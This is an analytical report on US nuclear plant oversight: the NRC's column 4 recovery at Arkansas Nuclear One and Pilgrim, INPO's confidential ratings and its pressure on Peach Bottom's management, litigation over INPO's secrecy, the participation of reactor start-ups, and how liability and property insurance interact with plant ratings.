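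The 2016 inspection covered much more than rigging and flood seals. Entergy had traced the plant's decline to 2007, and the NRC team checked that date and reviewed the plant's performance since then. The team examined how the company allocated money and staff, maintained equipment and trained people, and whether its system for fixing problems worked. It left out radiation and security, where earlier inspections had found acceptable performance.

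Entergy had cut staff across its plants in 2007 and 2013 without allowing for the needs of a site with two different reactor designs. Managers were supposed to reduce the workload to match but didn't. Experienced staff left in greater numbers than expected between 2012 and 2014. The plant reduced the amount and frequency of preventive maintenance, so equipment broke down more, and the urgent repairs disrupted the maintenance that remained. The process for funding upgrades approved only the most pressing work.

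An outside assessment of safety culture, commissioned by Entergy, found that staff had come to tolerate degraded equipment and sometimes treated it as normal. Managers accepted lower safety margins on paper or gave operators permanent workarounds. These were scattered across so many tracking systems that it was hard to tell how many there were. The NRC team interviewed 17 per cent of the general workforce and a slightly larger share of the groups that had scored worst in a survey. It found that workers were willing to raise safety concerns but were not confident that managers would deal with more routine problems.

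The inspectors wrote 16 findings of their own, all green. Many concerned the service water system, which carries cooling water to safety equipment. Since 2008, one of Unit 2's emergency diesels had received too little of this water. Staff had repeatedly diverted water to it from the heat exchangers that cool the reactor after shutdown. This kept the diesel barely within limits but used up margin elsewhere. The supports of Unit 2's service water pumps had not had a required visual examination since they were installed in 1991.

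In most of these cases the equipment could still function, and the inspectors documented the problem because it might have led to a failure later. Many of them would probably count as minor under the stricter screen of 2026, but they are also some of the most concrete evidence in the report that the operator had stopped taking care of the plant.

The team thought Entergy understood its decline but had left gaps in its plan to reverse it. The plan lacked objectives and adequate measures of whether the fixes had worked. Entergy had not investigated why its safety culture was weak, and had not recognised training or workers' failure to follow procedures as problem areas. It filled these gaps with further investigations and 14 action plans, most of them after the inspectors objected.

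The NRC still concluded that Entergy was operating the plant safely. The team had found no high-risk problems, the design was sound, and operators had become more cautious. The NRC could have ordered a shutdown in column 4, but it let both reactors keep running and relied on a confirmatory action letter.

### The 161 actions

Entergy sent the NRC its action plans on 17 May 2016, and the letter followed in June, listing 161 actions in six areas. According to an NRC press release, Marc Dapas, the head of the NRC's regional office, said the actions would be enough to correct the plant's significant deficiencies if Entergy carried them out effectively and inspectors confirmed it.

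Checking them took two years and eight follow-up inspections, according to NRC staff in the *Briefing on Results of the Agency Action Review Meeting* (2018). The regional office set up a separate branch for the plant. Senior NRC managers also went to Entergy's nuclear headquarters in Mississippi to meet its chief executive and several directors. The meeting was probably useful because the company had made the staff cuts, and the plant's managers could not have reversed them alone.

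Inspectors had to decide whether Entergy had completed each action and whether the action had worked. In 2017 the plant replaced the large heat exchangers that cool Unit 2 after shutdown, a job with hazards much like those of the stator lift. The inspectors judged that the crew had planned it thoroughly and carried it out safely. Operators also responded well when tornado damage to the grid caused a scram that May. Entergy had hired and trained more staff, repaired flood barriers throughout the plant, and begun replacing corroded service water pipes.

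The NRC had to repeat its inspection of Entergy's response to a separate white finding at Unit 2, and finished in March 2018. Three months later it closed the confirmatory action letter and moved both units straight to column 1. Entergy still had to replace some pipe and rewrite some procedures, which the NRC let it finish under normal inspection. According to the NRC, every finding and indicator at the plant was green in 2025, so the improvement seems to have lasted, or at least returned.

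At a public meeting in 2015, an NRC branch chief predicted that leaving column 4 would take at least two years. It took three years and three months, and the plant returned to normal oversight more than five years after the accident.

### What it cost

Arkansas Online (2015) reported that NRC inspectors spent 9,100 hours on the plant in 2014, before it entered column 4. A year's baseline inspection takes about 2,000 hours, though the two figures may not count the same activities.

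Entergy's bill was much larger. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2024 accounts, puts the cost of the physical damage, including clean-up and repairs, at about $95 million. NEIL, the industry's mutual insurer, paid $50 million of that, and Entergy recovered another $21 million through legal settlements.

Preparing for the column 4 inspection cost about $53 million in 2015. The company spent another $44 million in 2016 and $7 million in 2017 on supporting the inspections and on its improvement programme. The total was $104 million, though the 2016 and 2017 figures exclude the cost of fixing problems the extra inspections found. Column 4 therefore cost more than the accident's physical damage did, even before insurance payouts. In its notice of violation for the stator drop, the NRC required only a written explanation and a plan for correction.

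Entergy had the separate expense of buying electricity to replace the reactors' lost output. The state regulator had let the company postpone the question of charging customers for this. In 2023 Entergy gave up trying to recover the costs of the accident and wrote off about $78 million.

### Did the grade cause the repairs?

After a man died, Entergy would surely have repaired the turbine building and tightened its rules for heavy lifts even without a grade. According to the NRC team, the company also identified most of its own performance problems.

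The timing of the wider repairs suggests that the NRC's pressure mattered. Entergy's first investigation examined the contractor's mistakes with the rig and ignored Entergy's own part. The company didn't begin a second, into its failure to catch the bad design, until September 2014, after the NRC had cited it for apparent violations. The studies of training and safety culture came later still, when the column 4 team questioned their absence. It is hard to believe that Entergy would have reversed years of staff cuts so thoroughly if fixing the hatch seals had been enough to return it to column 1. The inspectors deserve some of the credit, but the plant's placement in column 4 brought 27 of them there and kept it under scrutiny until the work was done.

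The grade was much less useful for catching the decline early. Entergy and the NRC both dated the decline to 2007, but the findings that moved the plant to column 4 resulted from an accident six years later.

A run of unplanned scrams put Pilgrim, a one-reactor Entergy plant in Massachusetts that has since closed, in column 3 in late 2013. A year later inspectors judged Entergy's corrective actions inadequate and kept the plant there, as the NRC staff told the commissioners. A safety relief valve then failed to open during a scram in 2015, and the resulting white finding moved the plant to column 4. Pilgrim seems to have reached column 4 on white results alone, so under the 2026 rules it would probably have stayed in column 2. Entergy announced in autumn 2015 that it would close the plant by June 2019. The NRC still held the plant to 156 corrective actions, and it was in column 4 less than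 a year before closing, as Schneidmiller's *With Closure Looming, Pilgrim Keeps Low Safety Rating* reported. Pilgrim returned to column 1 in March 2019 and shut down permanently at the end of May.

When Entergy announced the closure, it put most of the blame on the electricity market. Cheap natural gas had lowered power prices enough to cost Pilgrim more than $40 million a year in revenue, and the company expected annual losses of $10 million to $30 million through 2017. It also estimated that responding to the NRC's column 4 inspection would cost $45 million to $60 million. Low prices look like the main cause, because the lost revenue would recur every year and most of the inspection cost would not. But the plant was already losing money, so a bill of that size was a good reason to stop investing in it, and the grade may well have brought the decision forward. Arkansas Nuclear One faced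 a similar bill and stayed open, but it belonged to a regulated utility and did not depend on the wholesale market as Pilgrim did.

Pilgrim is also fairly good evidence that the grade can lead an operator to make repairs. Entergy had little commercial reason to improve a plant with months left to run, and it could have tried to stay in column 4 until the plant closed. Instead, the staff went through thousands of hours of extra reviews and inspections, according to Entergy's *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Returned to Normal Regulatory Oversight*, and satisfied the NRC about three months before the reactor closed.

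## How INPO rates plants in confidence

The NRC's letters about Arkansas Nuclear One are public. INPO evaluated the plant over the same years, as it does every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, but it keeps its ratings private. Outsiders know about the rating system mostly from INPO's general descriptions, a few official inquiries, and papers about one plant, Peach Bottom, that became public because of its troubles.

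### From plant data to a number

As of 2011, an INPO evaluation took five to six weeks and a team of about 20 people, according to *Changing Business as Usual*. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit.

The team spent two weeks analysing data the plant had sent in advance, then about two weeks on site. Evaluators on site mostly watch people work. They follow jobs in each department and see how control-room crews handle emergencies in a simulator. When timing allows, they also observe start-ups, shutdowns and refuelling.

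The evaluators compare what they see with INPO's performance objectives and criteria, which INPO writes with the industry's help. These now cover 15 areas of a plant's work. The objectives are broad, and INPO discourages evaluators from treating them as a checklist. Some worksheets from a 1985 evaluation of Peach Bottom, since made public, show how this works. One objective was that the operations department should be organised to control operating activities effectively. The evaluators found recurring problems with operators' performance, housekeeping and leaks into the radioactive waste systems. They recommended that managers set high standards, explain them to the staff and hold people to them. INPO's evaluators could treat all these problems as symptoms of lax management, whereas an NRC inspector would have had to tie each one to a particular requirement and then estimate how much risk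 it added.

After the visit, the team spent a week writing its report and perhaps another week going over it with INPO's president. Senior INPO staff then told the plant's chief executive the results at an exit meeting. In a notice to union members, Bradshaw and Gaebel (2021) described a visit to the Nine Mile Point plant in New York. Twenty evaluators spent two weeks there and reported five strengths and two areas for improvement at the exit meeting. The written report was due about a month later. A plant must reply with the actions it plans to take, and later teams check whether those actions worked.

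INPO also gives the plant an overall number. The practice began in 1983, when INPO gave chief executives a set of indicators for each plant, including an assessment of overall performance. INPO based that assessment on the evaluations and on the judgement of team managers and senior staff, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO's public descriptions contain no formula for the number, so nobody outside INPO could reconstruct it, even with the full evaluation report. By contrast, anyone with the NRC's findings can work out a plant's column in the Action Matrix.

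### The scale and who gets what

The table combines INPO's 2007 descriptions of the ratings with the distribution that the Deepwater Horizon commission reported in 2011.

| Rating | Typical features | Share of plants, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Excellent": strong leaders, self-critical staff, exceptionally reliable equipment | About 40% |
| 2 | Similar strengths to a plant rated 1 | 40 to 50% |
| 3 or 4 | May include low standards, little self-criticism, widespread equipment problems, gaps in basic knowledge | 10 to 15% |
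| 5 | Safety margin substantially reduced | None since the late 1980s |

There were 66 plant sites in 2011, so roughly seven to ten of them had a 3 or a 4.

INPO still uses the scale from 1 to 5, according to its January 2025 contribution to the NRC's treaty report. The union notice at Nine Mile Point, a plant then rated 2, gave the scale as 1 to 4. Probably nobody there thought a 5 was realistic, since no plant had received one for about three decades.

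Unlike the Action Matrix, the INPO scale separates good plants from very good ones. A plant with only green results is in column 1 of the matrix whether it is outstanding or just adequate. By contrast, more than half of the plants in 2011 could have gained from a better INPO rating.

Comparing ratings over time is harder. INPO wrote in 2007 that the number of plants rated 1 or 2 had stayed roughly constant while its standards rose, so a plant had to improve just to keep its rating. By 2025 it was reporting that far fewer plants fell into the lower categories than a decade earlier. Plants may well have improved, but outsiders can't rule out that INPO's evaluators became more lenient.

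### What INPO has changed since 2011

With an evaluation every two years, a plant could start to decline soon after the team left and go unexamined until the next evaluation. In the second half of 2014, INPO began to monitor plants continuously. Each monitoring leader now follows about six plants, usually belonging to the same company, and looks for early signs of decline in their operating data. All the monitoring leaders review performance together twice a quarter, and each plant's managers get a written summary just as often.

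INPO also changed its visits in 2021. Plants still have a full peer review under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international body whose Atlanta centre INPO runs. These reviews have traditionally used teams of 18 to 25 people. Two years after each one, INPO now makes a "continuum site visit" with a basic team of four: the monitoring leader, a specialist in how organisations work, a senior INPO representative and one person from the industry. INPO adds people when a plant's performance calls for it. The visit still includes simulator exercises and ends with a number from 1 to 5.

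INPO's teams now assess "sustainability" as well, meaning whether a plant has the habits that would keep its performance high. INPO's department managers also forecast how the plant will do over the next six months in each of 13 areas. INPO uses performance and sustainability together to place each plant at one of three levels of engagement:

- **Monitoring** is for exemplary plants that find and fix their own weaknesses. INPO has only routine contact with them.
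- **Augmented Monitoring** is for strong plants with some gaps. They need a detailed improvement plan, and INPO arranges targeted help if progress is too slow.
- **Full Monitoring** is for plants that pose a higher risk and generally could not recover without outside help. INPO can place a plant at this level in "Special Focus" and require it to take recovery actions.

These levels serve a similar purpose to the columns of the Action Matrix, but INPO can move a plant between levels based on a forecast, while the NRC normally needs a coloured result first. A forecast would have been most useful for a plant like Arkansas Nuclear One, which Entergy and the NRC both thought had been declining since 2007.

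INPO says it made the 2021 changes partly to reduce the burden on its best performers. A team of four can't watch a plant as closely as a team of 20. INPO therefore now depends more on its monitoring data, which come largely from the plants, to decide where to send more people.

### The chief executives' meeting

INPO can't fine a company or order a reactor to shut down. Its ratings matter mainly because of who hears them.

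INPO holds a conference for chief executives each year, usually in November. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported that INPO's president takes the heads of the utilities (26 in 2011) into a private room and tells them every plant's rating. A chief executive whose plant is rated 4 must explain the rating on the spot. Others with low-rated plants usually describe how they are addressing the problems, and their peers may offer to lend them staff. The commission wrote that the meeting was not intended to shame anyone, but it is hard to see how it could avoid it.

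At a conference dinner, INPO congratulates the plants rated 1, the top rating, in front of everyone and does not mention the rest. A former chief nuclear officer compared receiving a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

The arrangement works because the audience is small and expert. The heads of other nuclear utilities know what a rating of 3 means, and they have reason to care because an accident at one plant would damage the whole industry. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, named his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared exposure. A newspaper reader would struggle to interpret the rating, and a company's public relations staff could explain it away.

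Peer pressure may not be enough, so INPO has a written policy for members that ignore INPO, refuse to fix a significant safety problem or perform poorly for a long time. The policy also applies when the separate board that accredits training programmes puts a member's programme on probation or withdraws its accreditation. INPO has gone to members' chief executives and directors, and has had companies appear before its own board. As a last resort, it can suspend a member, which could then lose its insurance.

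As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. Members may take the threat of suspension so seriously that they always give in first, or INPO may be very reluctant to carry it out. The Peach Bottom case offers some support for both explanations.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Philadelphia Electric Company ran the two operating reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a 12-page confidential letter about the plant to a special committee of the company's board. A senior executive at the company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988). The letter and its attachments describe in unusual detail how INPO deals with a badly run plant, although from INPO's point of view.

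INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the chief executive, James Everett, and the chief operating officer. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Before the exit meeting, Pate wrote to Everett that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". The managers were so defensive at the meeting that Pate sent a special letter afterward.

The pressure continued through 1986. A small INPO team checked on progress in April, and Pate went to Philadelphia to meet the two executives privately about an incident in which operators had mishandled control rods. The NRC was making similar complaints. Its June assessment criticised the managers for failing to hold anyone accountable, and its chairman met Everett in November. After an evaluation in October, INPO raised the rating slightly, to 4.

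On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The company's investigation later collected allegations that nearly every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Witnesses also described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO had recognised poor supervision and bad attitudes among the operators more than a year earlier, but its evaluators apparently did not discover the sleeping. They would have been unlikely to see it on a scheduled visit, when operators knew outsiders were watching. The NRC learned of it from engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired from General Electric to make the crews more professional. The engineers had first complained to the utility's managers, without result.

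Peach Bottom kept running for nearly 15 months after INPO told the company about its first rating of 5, although the Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that a 5 triggers a shutdown. If INPO has since made a shutdown automatic, it has not yet had to apply the rule.

After the shutdown, the company blamed the plant rather than head office, pointing out that its other nuclear plant, Limerick, was doing well. INPO thought Limerick was the exception, because new plants usually started with a company's best people. In August 1987 Pate told the board's special committee that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but the improvements would probably not last without fundamental changes at head office. The NRC's commissioners also rejected the company's explanation in September. INPO evaluated the plant again that month and gave it another 5. When the team presented its findings in October, Everett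 in effect asked why INPO was still raising these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In his January 1988 letter, Pate blamed senior management. The company had removed operators and supervisors but apparently nobody at head office, and the same managers who had failed for years still held the key posts. Pate wanted new people from outside and said that those responsible should be held accountable. He also asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC, and he sent copies for every director.

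Austin replied in the covering letter to the NRC that INPO had raised no new substantive issues. He wrote that the company's senior management accepted full responsibility and was already looking for an outsider to lead the nuclear division.

On 7 March, eight weeks after Pate's letter, Philadelphia Electric Company announced a new president, Joseph Paquette, and a new head of nuclear operations, Corbin McNeill, according to its *PE Elects President and Top Nuclear Officer* (1988). NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that Everett was to retire. NRC minutes show that Paquette spoke as chairman and chief executive when the company later reported to the commissioners on its progress towards a restart.

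INPO probably helped to remove the company's leadership. It gave the directors an expert judgement that contradicted what their executives were telling them, and it asked the company to share that judgement with the insurer and co-owners. But INPO had been criticising the same managers since 1984 with little effect. The directors had much more reason to listen once the NRC had closed the plant and refused to accept the company's explanation. Rees similarly thought that INPO's private pressure depends a good deal on the public regulator standing behind it.

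### Is the secrecy necessary?

The Peach Bottom papers include a good example of the frankness that INPO says its secrecy protects. After the 1984 evaluation, INPO gave the company's executives some comments that it considered too subjective for the written report. One comment, which was close to the root of the problem, was that plant managers were reluctant to enforce high standards because they expected their superiors to overrule them. An NRC inspector would find this reluctance very hard to document as a violation, and a plant manager would be unlikely to admit it in an interview that the local newspaper might print.

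Secrecy also makes the ratings more useful to the chief executives. An executive can admit a weakness in a closed meeting without worrying about shareholders or a lawsuit. INPO's members try to keep its documents out of litigation. Members also agree not to use each other's results for commercial advantage.

The secrecy has never been complete. Workers at Nine Mile Point knew their plant's rating, and their union posted it online. NRC (2020) lists more than a dozen INPO evaluations from 1981 to 1983 that the agency has released under the Freedom of Information Act. INPO's evaluations evidently stayed frank after those disclosures, though INPO might reasonably answer that releasing a few old reports is very different from routinely publishing them.

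A legal dispute over INPO's reports nearly tested the claim about frankness. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the advocacy group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for reports in which INPO analysed significant events at plants. INPO's analysts had relied on candid interviews with plant workers to write these reports, which were separate from its plant evaluations. INPO gave them to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency keep them private. The NRC refused the request under an exemption for confidential commercial information.

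The case lasted almost nine years. In 1991 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk. The full court then took over the case. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), it ruled seven to four that information given voluntarily to the government is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. The ruling made the employees' testimony unnecessary. INPO did not customarily release its reports, so the NRC could withhold them. In March 1993 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, according to the Justice Department (1993).

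Critical Mass had warned that such a rule would let an agency and an industry work together to hide information, because the agency could accept a voluntary report when it had the power to demand one. The group alleged that the NRC had already done this by dropping plans for much broader mandatory reporting once INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority answered that the law did not require agencies to use their powers in the way that would give the public the most information.

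Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented. She argued that a company could now make a type of information confidential just by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that no judge would ask whether the custom was reasonable. Her objection seems right, but the majority also made a practical argument that voluntary reports need protection because people will stop cooperating if the government betrays their confidence. It treated this as common sense, however, and the court never heard from the workers whose candour was at issue.

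The NRC also keeps INPO's plant evaluations private by not holding copies. Under its 1990 procedures, resident inspectors had to read the reports at the plant and record that they had done so, but they could not take them away or base regulatory action on them. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. It did find that in 1982 the NRC had cut back a type of special inspection of plant management because INPO was doing similar work.

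The auditors also found that secrecy kept some safety information from the public. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to send plants a public notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already sent a private one. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants. They dropped it when INPO sent plants its own report, which the public could not see. The loss was small, since the NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, but the GAO still recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO sent.

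Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to deal with problems INPO had raised in all eight areas it evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Some difference was inevitable, because INPO's standards are higher than the law requires and many of the weaknesses it records break no rule. But because the reports are secret, outsiders can't easily judge how much of the gap this explains.

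Critics also doubt that a body can be tough on the companies that fund and govern it. Pate's letter is strong evidence that INPO could be, since he told the directors of a member company that its leadership had failed and urged them to replace managers. But the letter doesn't make up for the lack of a public check. The NRC's published criticisms gave people living near Peach Bottom some warning, but they couldn't have known that INPO had put the plant in its lowest category more than a year before the shutdown.

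INPO must make sure that the NRC hears of reportable violations, which closes part of this gap. The NRC's 1990 procedures also required resident inspectors to confirm that the company had reported every significant safety issue INPO had found. But a low rating is not itself a violation, so INPO's duty does not cover it.

### Reactor start-ups outside INPO

INPO's work depends on companies agreeing to take part. Every utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but many of the companies now designing small or unconventional reactors have not joined.

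*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, April 2026) covers nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors. Only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, which is separate from utility membership. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said taking part was possible but made no commitment. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

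Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to the reactor developer Aalo, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. He also questioned how well a model built around large plants would fit small ones. Aalo planned to use INPO's best practices in the meantime. That is sensible for a company without an operating reactor, but it spares managers the pressure of having competitors inspect their plant and of explaining a bad rating to them.

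Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, gave a simpler reason. Start-ups are trying to make money and question any cost that doesn't obviously help. Established utilities have seen their plants run more reliably during INPO's decades of oversight. Start-ups have no such experience and are more likely to see that oversight as red tape.

Jeff Place, an INPO executive, argued that good operation saves money because recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million. That figure presumably reflects large plants, so it may not persuade a company planning a much smaller reactor. Place also argued that an accident at any company would put the whole industry at risk.

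INPO accepts that it developed around large conventional reactors. It has set up an advisory committee so that newcomers can influence how it works with them, and it hopes to help them train operators, which utilities have traditionally done. By April 2026, eleven reactor vendors were in its supplier programme, seven more companies had signed confidentiality agreements with it, and it had begun talking to another five. Many of the start-ups are years from generating electricity. Some may join when they need insurance, because insurers refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

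The established utilities have the most to lose if the start-ups stay out of INPO. The public reaction to an accident at a start-up would also affect the utilities' plants, and the start-up's managers would never have had to face the utilities in INPO's private meeting.

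## How plant ratings affect insurance

An INPO rating affects the price of only one of the two main kinds of insurance that a plant's owner carries. NEIL, the owners' mutual insurer, covers damage to the plant and income lost during outages, and it charges less for plants that INPO rates highly. A separate pool of insurers covers harm to the public, and this pool makes its own assessment of each plant. After a very large accident, the operators of all the other large reactors would also have to contribute.

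### Liability to the public

In the 1950s, electricity companies were wary of building reactors because a single accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability and, in return, required them to arrange money for victims in advance. It directs all claims to the plant's operator, so people harmed by an accident don't have to prove whose fault it was.

The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of accident cover as of July 2025. The first is a $500 million policy for each site from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the only pool that writes this cover. If claims exceed that, every operator in the scheme must pay up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. With 95 participating reactors, this second layer can provide about $15 billion. A court can add 5 per cent, or about $7.9 million per reactor,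 which brings the total for one accident to roughly $16.3 billion. The ANI policy makes up only about 3 per cent of that total.

Operators would pay the second layer in yearly instalments. In 2020 these were capped at about $20.5 million per reactor, so the full charge would have taken nearly seven years to collect. Claims from the Three Mile Island accident never reached the second layer. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of $140 million available.

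The charge is the same for every reactor, however well its owner runs it, so a company can lose hundreds of millions of dollars because of an accident at someone else's plant. The scheme covers reactors of at least 100 megawatts, according to the NRC's treaty report. The very small reactors that some start-ups are planning would probably fall outside it, so those companies would lack this reason to care how others run their plants.

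### How the liability insurers rate a reactor

There have been too few accidents for ANI to calculate premiums statistically, so its underwriters rely on judgement. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for Congress that drew heavily on ANI's own account, describes the factors these underwriters consider. Size and location usually matter most, because a large reactor near a city could do more damage. The underwriters also compare each reactor's operating record, including its releases of radioactivity, abnormal events and regulatory performance, with the records of all the others they insure. They then reduce the premium for a good record or increase it for a bad one.

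American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) adjusts its premiums separately from anything NEIL does with INPO's ratings. It sends its own engineers to inspect plants, partly to collect information for setting premiums, according to its *Engineering for Safety*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls the result the Engineering Rating Factor and reports that it correlates with NRC reports and with an INPO safety index. Some of the correlation with the NRC is inevitable because ANI includes regulatory performance in its rating. ANI, the NRC and INPO seem to agree broadly on which plants are weak, but they could all be missing the same problems.

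Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks the nuclear insurers have priced their risk well. He cites a 1981 study that used premiums to work out the accident rate the insurers seemed to expect, which was about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. The Rasmussen Report, then the latest government-commissioned estimate, had put it at one in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

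That counts in the insurers' favour, but premiums also include profit and a margin for ignorance, so the insurers may have been right partly because they were cautious. An insurer can also estimate the average risk well without being able to tell a good plant from a bad one, as a rating must.

ANI's refunds make a plant's own record matter even less. The pool puts about 75 per cent of each premium into a reserve for claims and returns part of it ten years later, depending on the whole industry's claims history. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the refund in 2018 was about 92 per cent of the reserve from 2008, or roughly 69 per cent of the premiums. For premiums paid in 1989, policyholders got back only 16 per cent. A difference that large would outweigh a 20 per cent credit for good performance, and it affects well-run and badly run plants alike.

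### NEIL's use of INPO's ratings

After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that a licensee might not be able to afford to clean up its site. It now requires each reactor site to carry at least $1.06 billion of on-site insurance, to pay for stabilising and decontaminating the plant after an accident. Only NEIL currently sells this cover. ANI stopped insuring plants' property directly in the late 1990s, though it still reinsures some of NEIL's risk.

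NEIL is a mutual, so its members bear one another's losses. It can stop paying distributions to policyholders, and if it needs more money, it can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral so that they can pay this charge. AM Best (2024), an agency that rates insurers' finances, noted that NEIL had never imposed it.

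Insurance can make accidents more likely, because an owner who doesn't bear the full cost has less reason to prevent them (moral hazard). For example, NEIL paid for about half the damage at Arkansas Nuclear One. According to Trout, insurers can counter this by pricing each customer's risk separately, inspecting, and attaching conditions to the coverage. NEIL does all three. It has its own loss-prevention engineers and uses INPO for much of the rest of this work.

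In 2011, plants with top INPO ratings paid lower premiums than other plants, according to *Changing Business as Usual*. If "top" meant a rating of 1, about 26 of the 66 sites qualified. At that time, the insurer NEIL could see only the ratings, and only at INPO's offices. INPO's members have since told INPO to make copies of its evaluation reports available to NEIL. NEIL reviews the reports for problems that could affect whether it can insure a member, according to INPO's part of the NRC's treaty report, and the results also affect members' rates.

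A full report should be much more useful to NEIL's engineers than a numerical rating, because it describes what is wrong. Sharing reports with the insurer also limits INPO's argument for secrecy, since plant staff are apparently expected to speak frankly even though their employer's insurer may read the report and charge more. INPO must therefore be concerned mainly about outsiders such as journalists and litigants.

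The size of the discount is not public. Outsiders also can't tell whether NEIL treats plants rated 2 differently from plants rated 3, or only rewards top-rated plants.

### What a better rating is worth

A rough estimate is still possible. Weiss Ratings' *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd* gives NEIL's net premiums as $254.66 million, in a rating dated December 2023. Suppose that all of this came from American nuclear sites, that there were 58 of them (the number of operating sites ANI insured in 2019), and that each paid the same. Suppose also that a good rating cut the premium by 20 per cent:

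average premium = $254.66 million / 58 = $4.4 million a year

value of the discount = 20% × $4.4 million = $0.88 million a year

The total may include some European and other business, which would make the true figure for an American site lower. It could also be higher, because net premiums leave out what NEIL pays its reinsurers and fewer reactors are operating now than in 2019. Large sites presumably pay more than small ones.

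ANI's premiums are easier to estimate because the NRC publishes averages. In 2025 the average annual premium was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor and $1.5 million across all sites. On a $1.5 million premium, a 20 per cent credit would save $300,000 a year, before any refund, and a 30 per cent surcharge would add $450,000.

On these assumptions, NEIL's discount is worth about as much as avoiding one scram every 11 years, if a scram costs $10 million, as INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho. Even if a top rating made NEIL's cover free, the owner would save less than $5 million a year, half the cost of one scram.

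The table compares the discount with other sums that a site's owner might gain or lose.

| Item | Approximate size per site |
|---|---|
| 20% off ANI's premium | $0.3 million a year |
| 20% off NEIL's premium | $0.9 million a year |
| Recovery from one simple scram | $10 million |
| NEIL's largest possible extra charge | $44 million |
| Entergy's spending on the column 4 inspections and improvement programme at Arkansas Nuclear One | $104 million over three years |
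| Largest Price-Anderson charge, two reactors | $332 million |

Place was arguing for INPO, so he had a reason to choose a high estimate of the scram's cost. If the true cost were $5 million, the discount would still equal the cost of only about one scram every six years. The comparison would change if NEIL's discount were several times larger than 20 per cent, or if a few sites paid premiums far above the average.

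Owners therefore have much stronger financial reasons than the insurance premium to run a reliable plant. Camacho mentions 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled how INPO affected the fleet. It found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, even when the aim was safety. An owner who follows INPO's advice probably gains far more from selling the extra electricity than from cheaper insurance.

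The premium could matter more for weaknesses that don't interrupt production. The worn flood seals at Arkansas Nuclear One cost Entergy nothing until water came through them. If INPO's evaluators had lowered the plant's rating for tolerating such defects, Entergy would have paid for the neglect every year through a higher premium. But $0.9 million would pay for only a handful of engineers, so it seems unlikely to deter large staff cuts. The incentive is even weaker where a state regulator lets a utility recover its operating costs from customers, who may then pay the higher premium.

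### Losing cover, shared losses and peer pressure

*Changing Business as Usual* concluded that utilities have "a tremendous financial incentive" to follow INPO's recommendations. The premium discount is too small to support that conclusion, but the Deepwater Horizon commission also pointed to a much larger threat, the loss of insurance. NEIL expects its members to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and if a member left INPO, NEIL's board would quickly discuss removing its insurance. Without that insurance, the company would have trouble meeting the NRC's $1.06 billion coverage requirement, because nobody else sells it.

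The threat of losing insurance is probably a large part of why every utility with a nuclear plant stays in INPO. It explains less well why a plant rated 2 tries to become a 1, because the owner knows that withdrawing insurance would be far too drastic a response to a mediocre rating. INPO mentions whether NEIL can insure a member, which suggests that a very bad report could put a plant's insurance in doubt, but neither organisation has said publicly how bad the report would have to be.

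Devanney, a critic of the NRC who writes about nuclear power, puts more weight on the Price-Anderson system. In his account, Three Mile Island made plant owners realise that they were one another's insurers, so they set up INPO. Under Price-Anderson, a company with two reactors could owe $332 million for an accident it had no part in.

The bill is also very unlikely, though. Suppose each of the 92 other operating reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, and one such accident in ten is bad enough to trigger the full charge. The company's expected loss is then:

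92 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 × $332 million = about $0.3 million a year

That average is less than the estimated discount from NEIL. A company may reasonably worry more about one ruinous bill than the average would suggest, but the shared liability alone doesn't seem large enough to explain why utilities lend INPO hundreds of staff each year.

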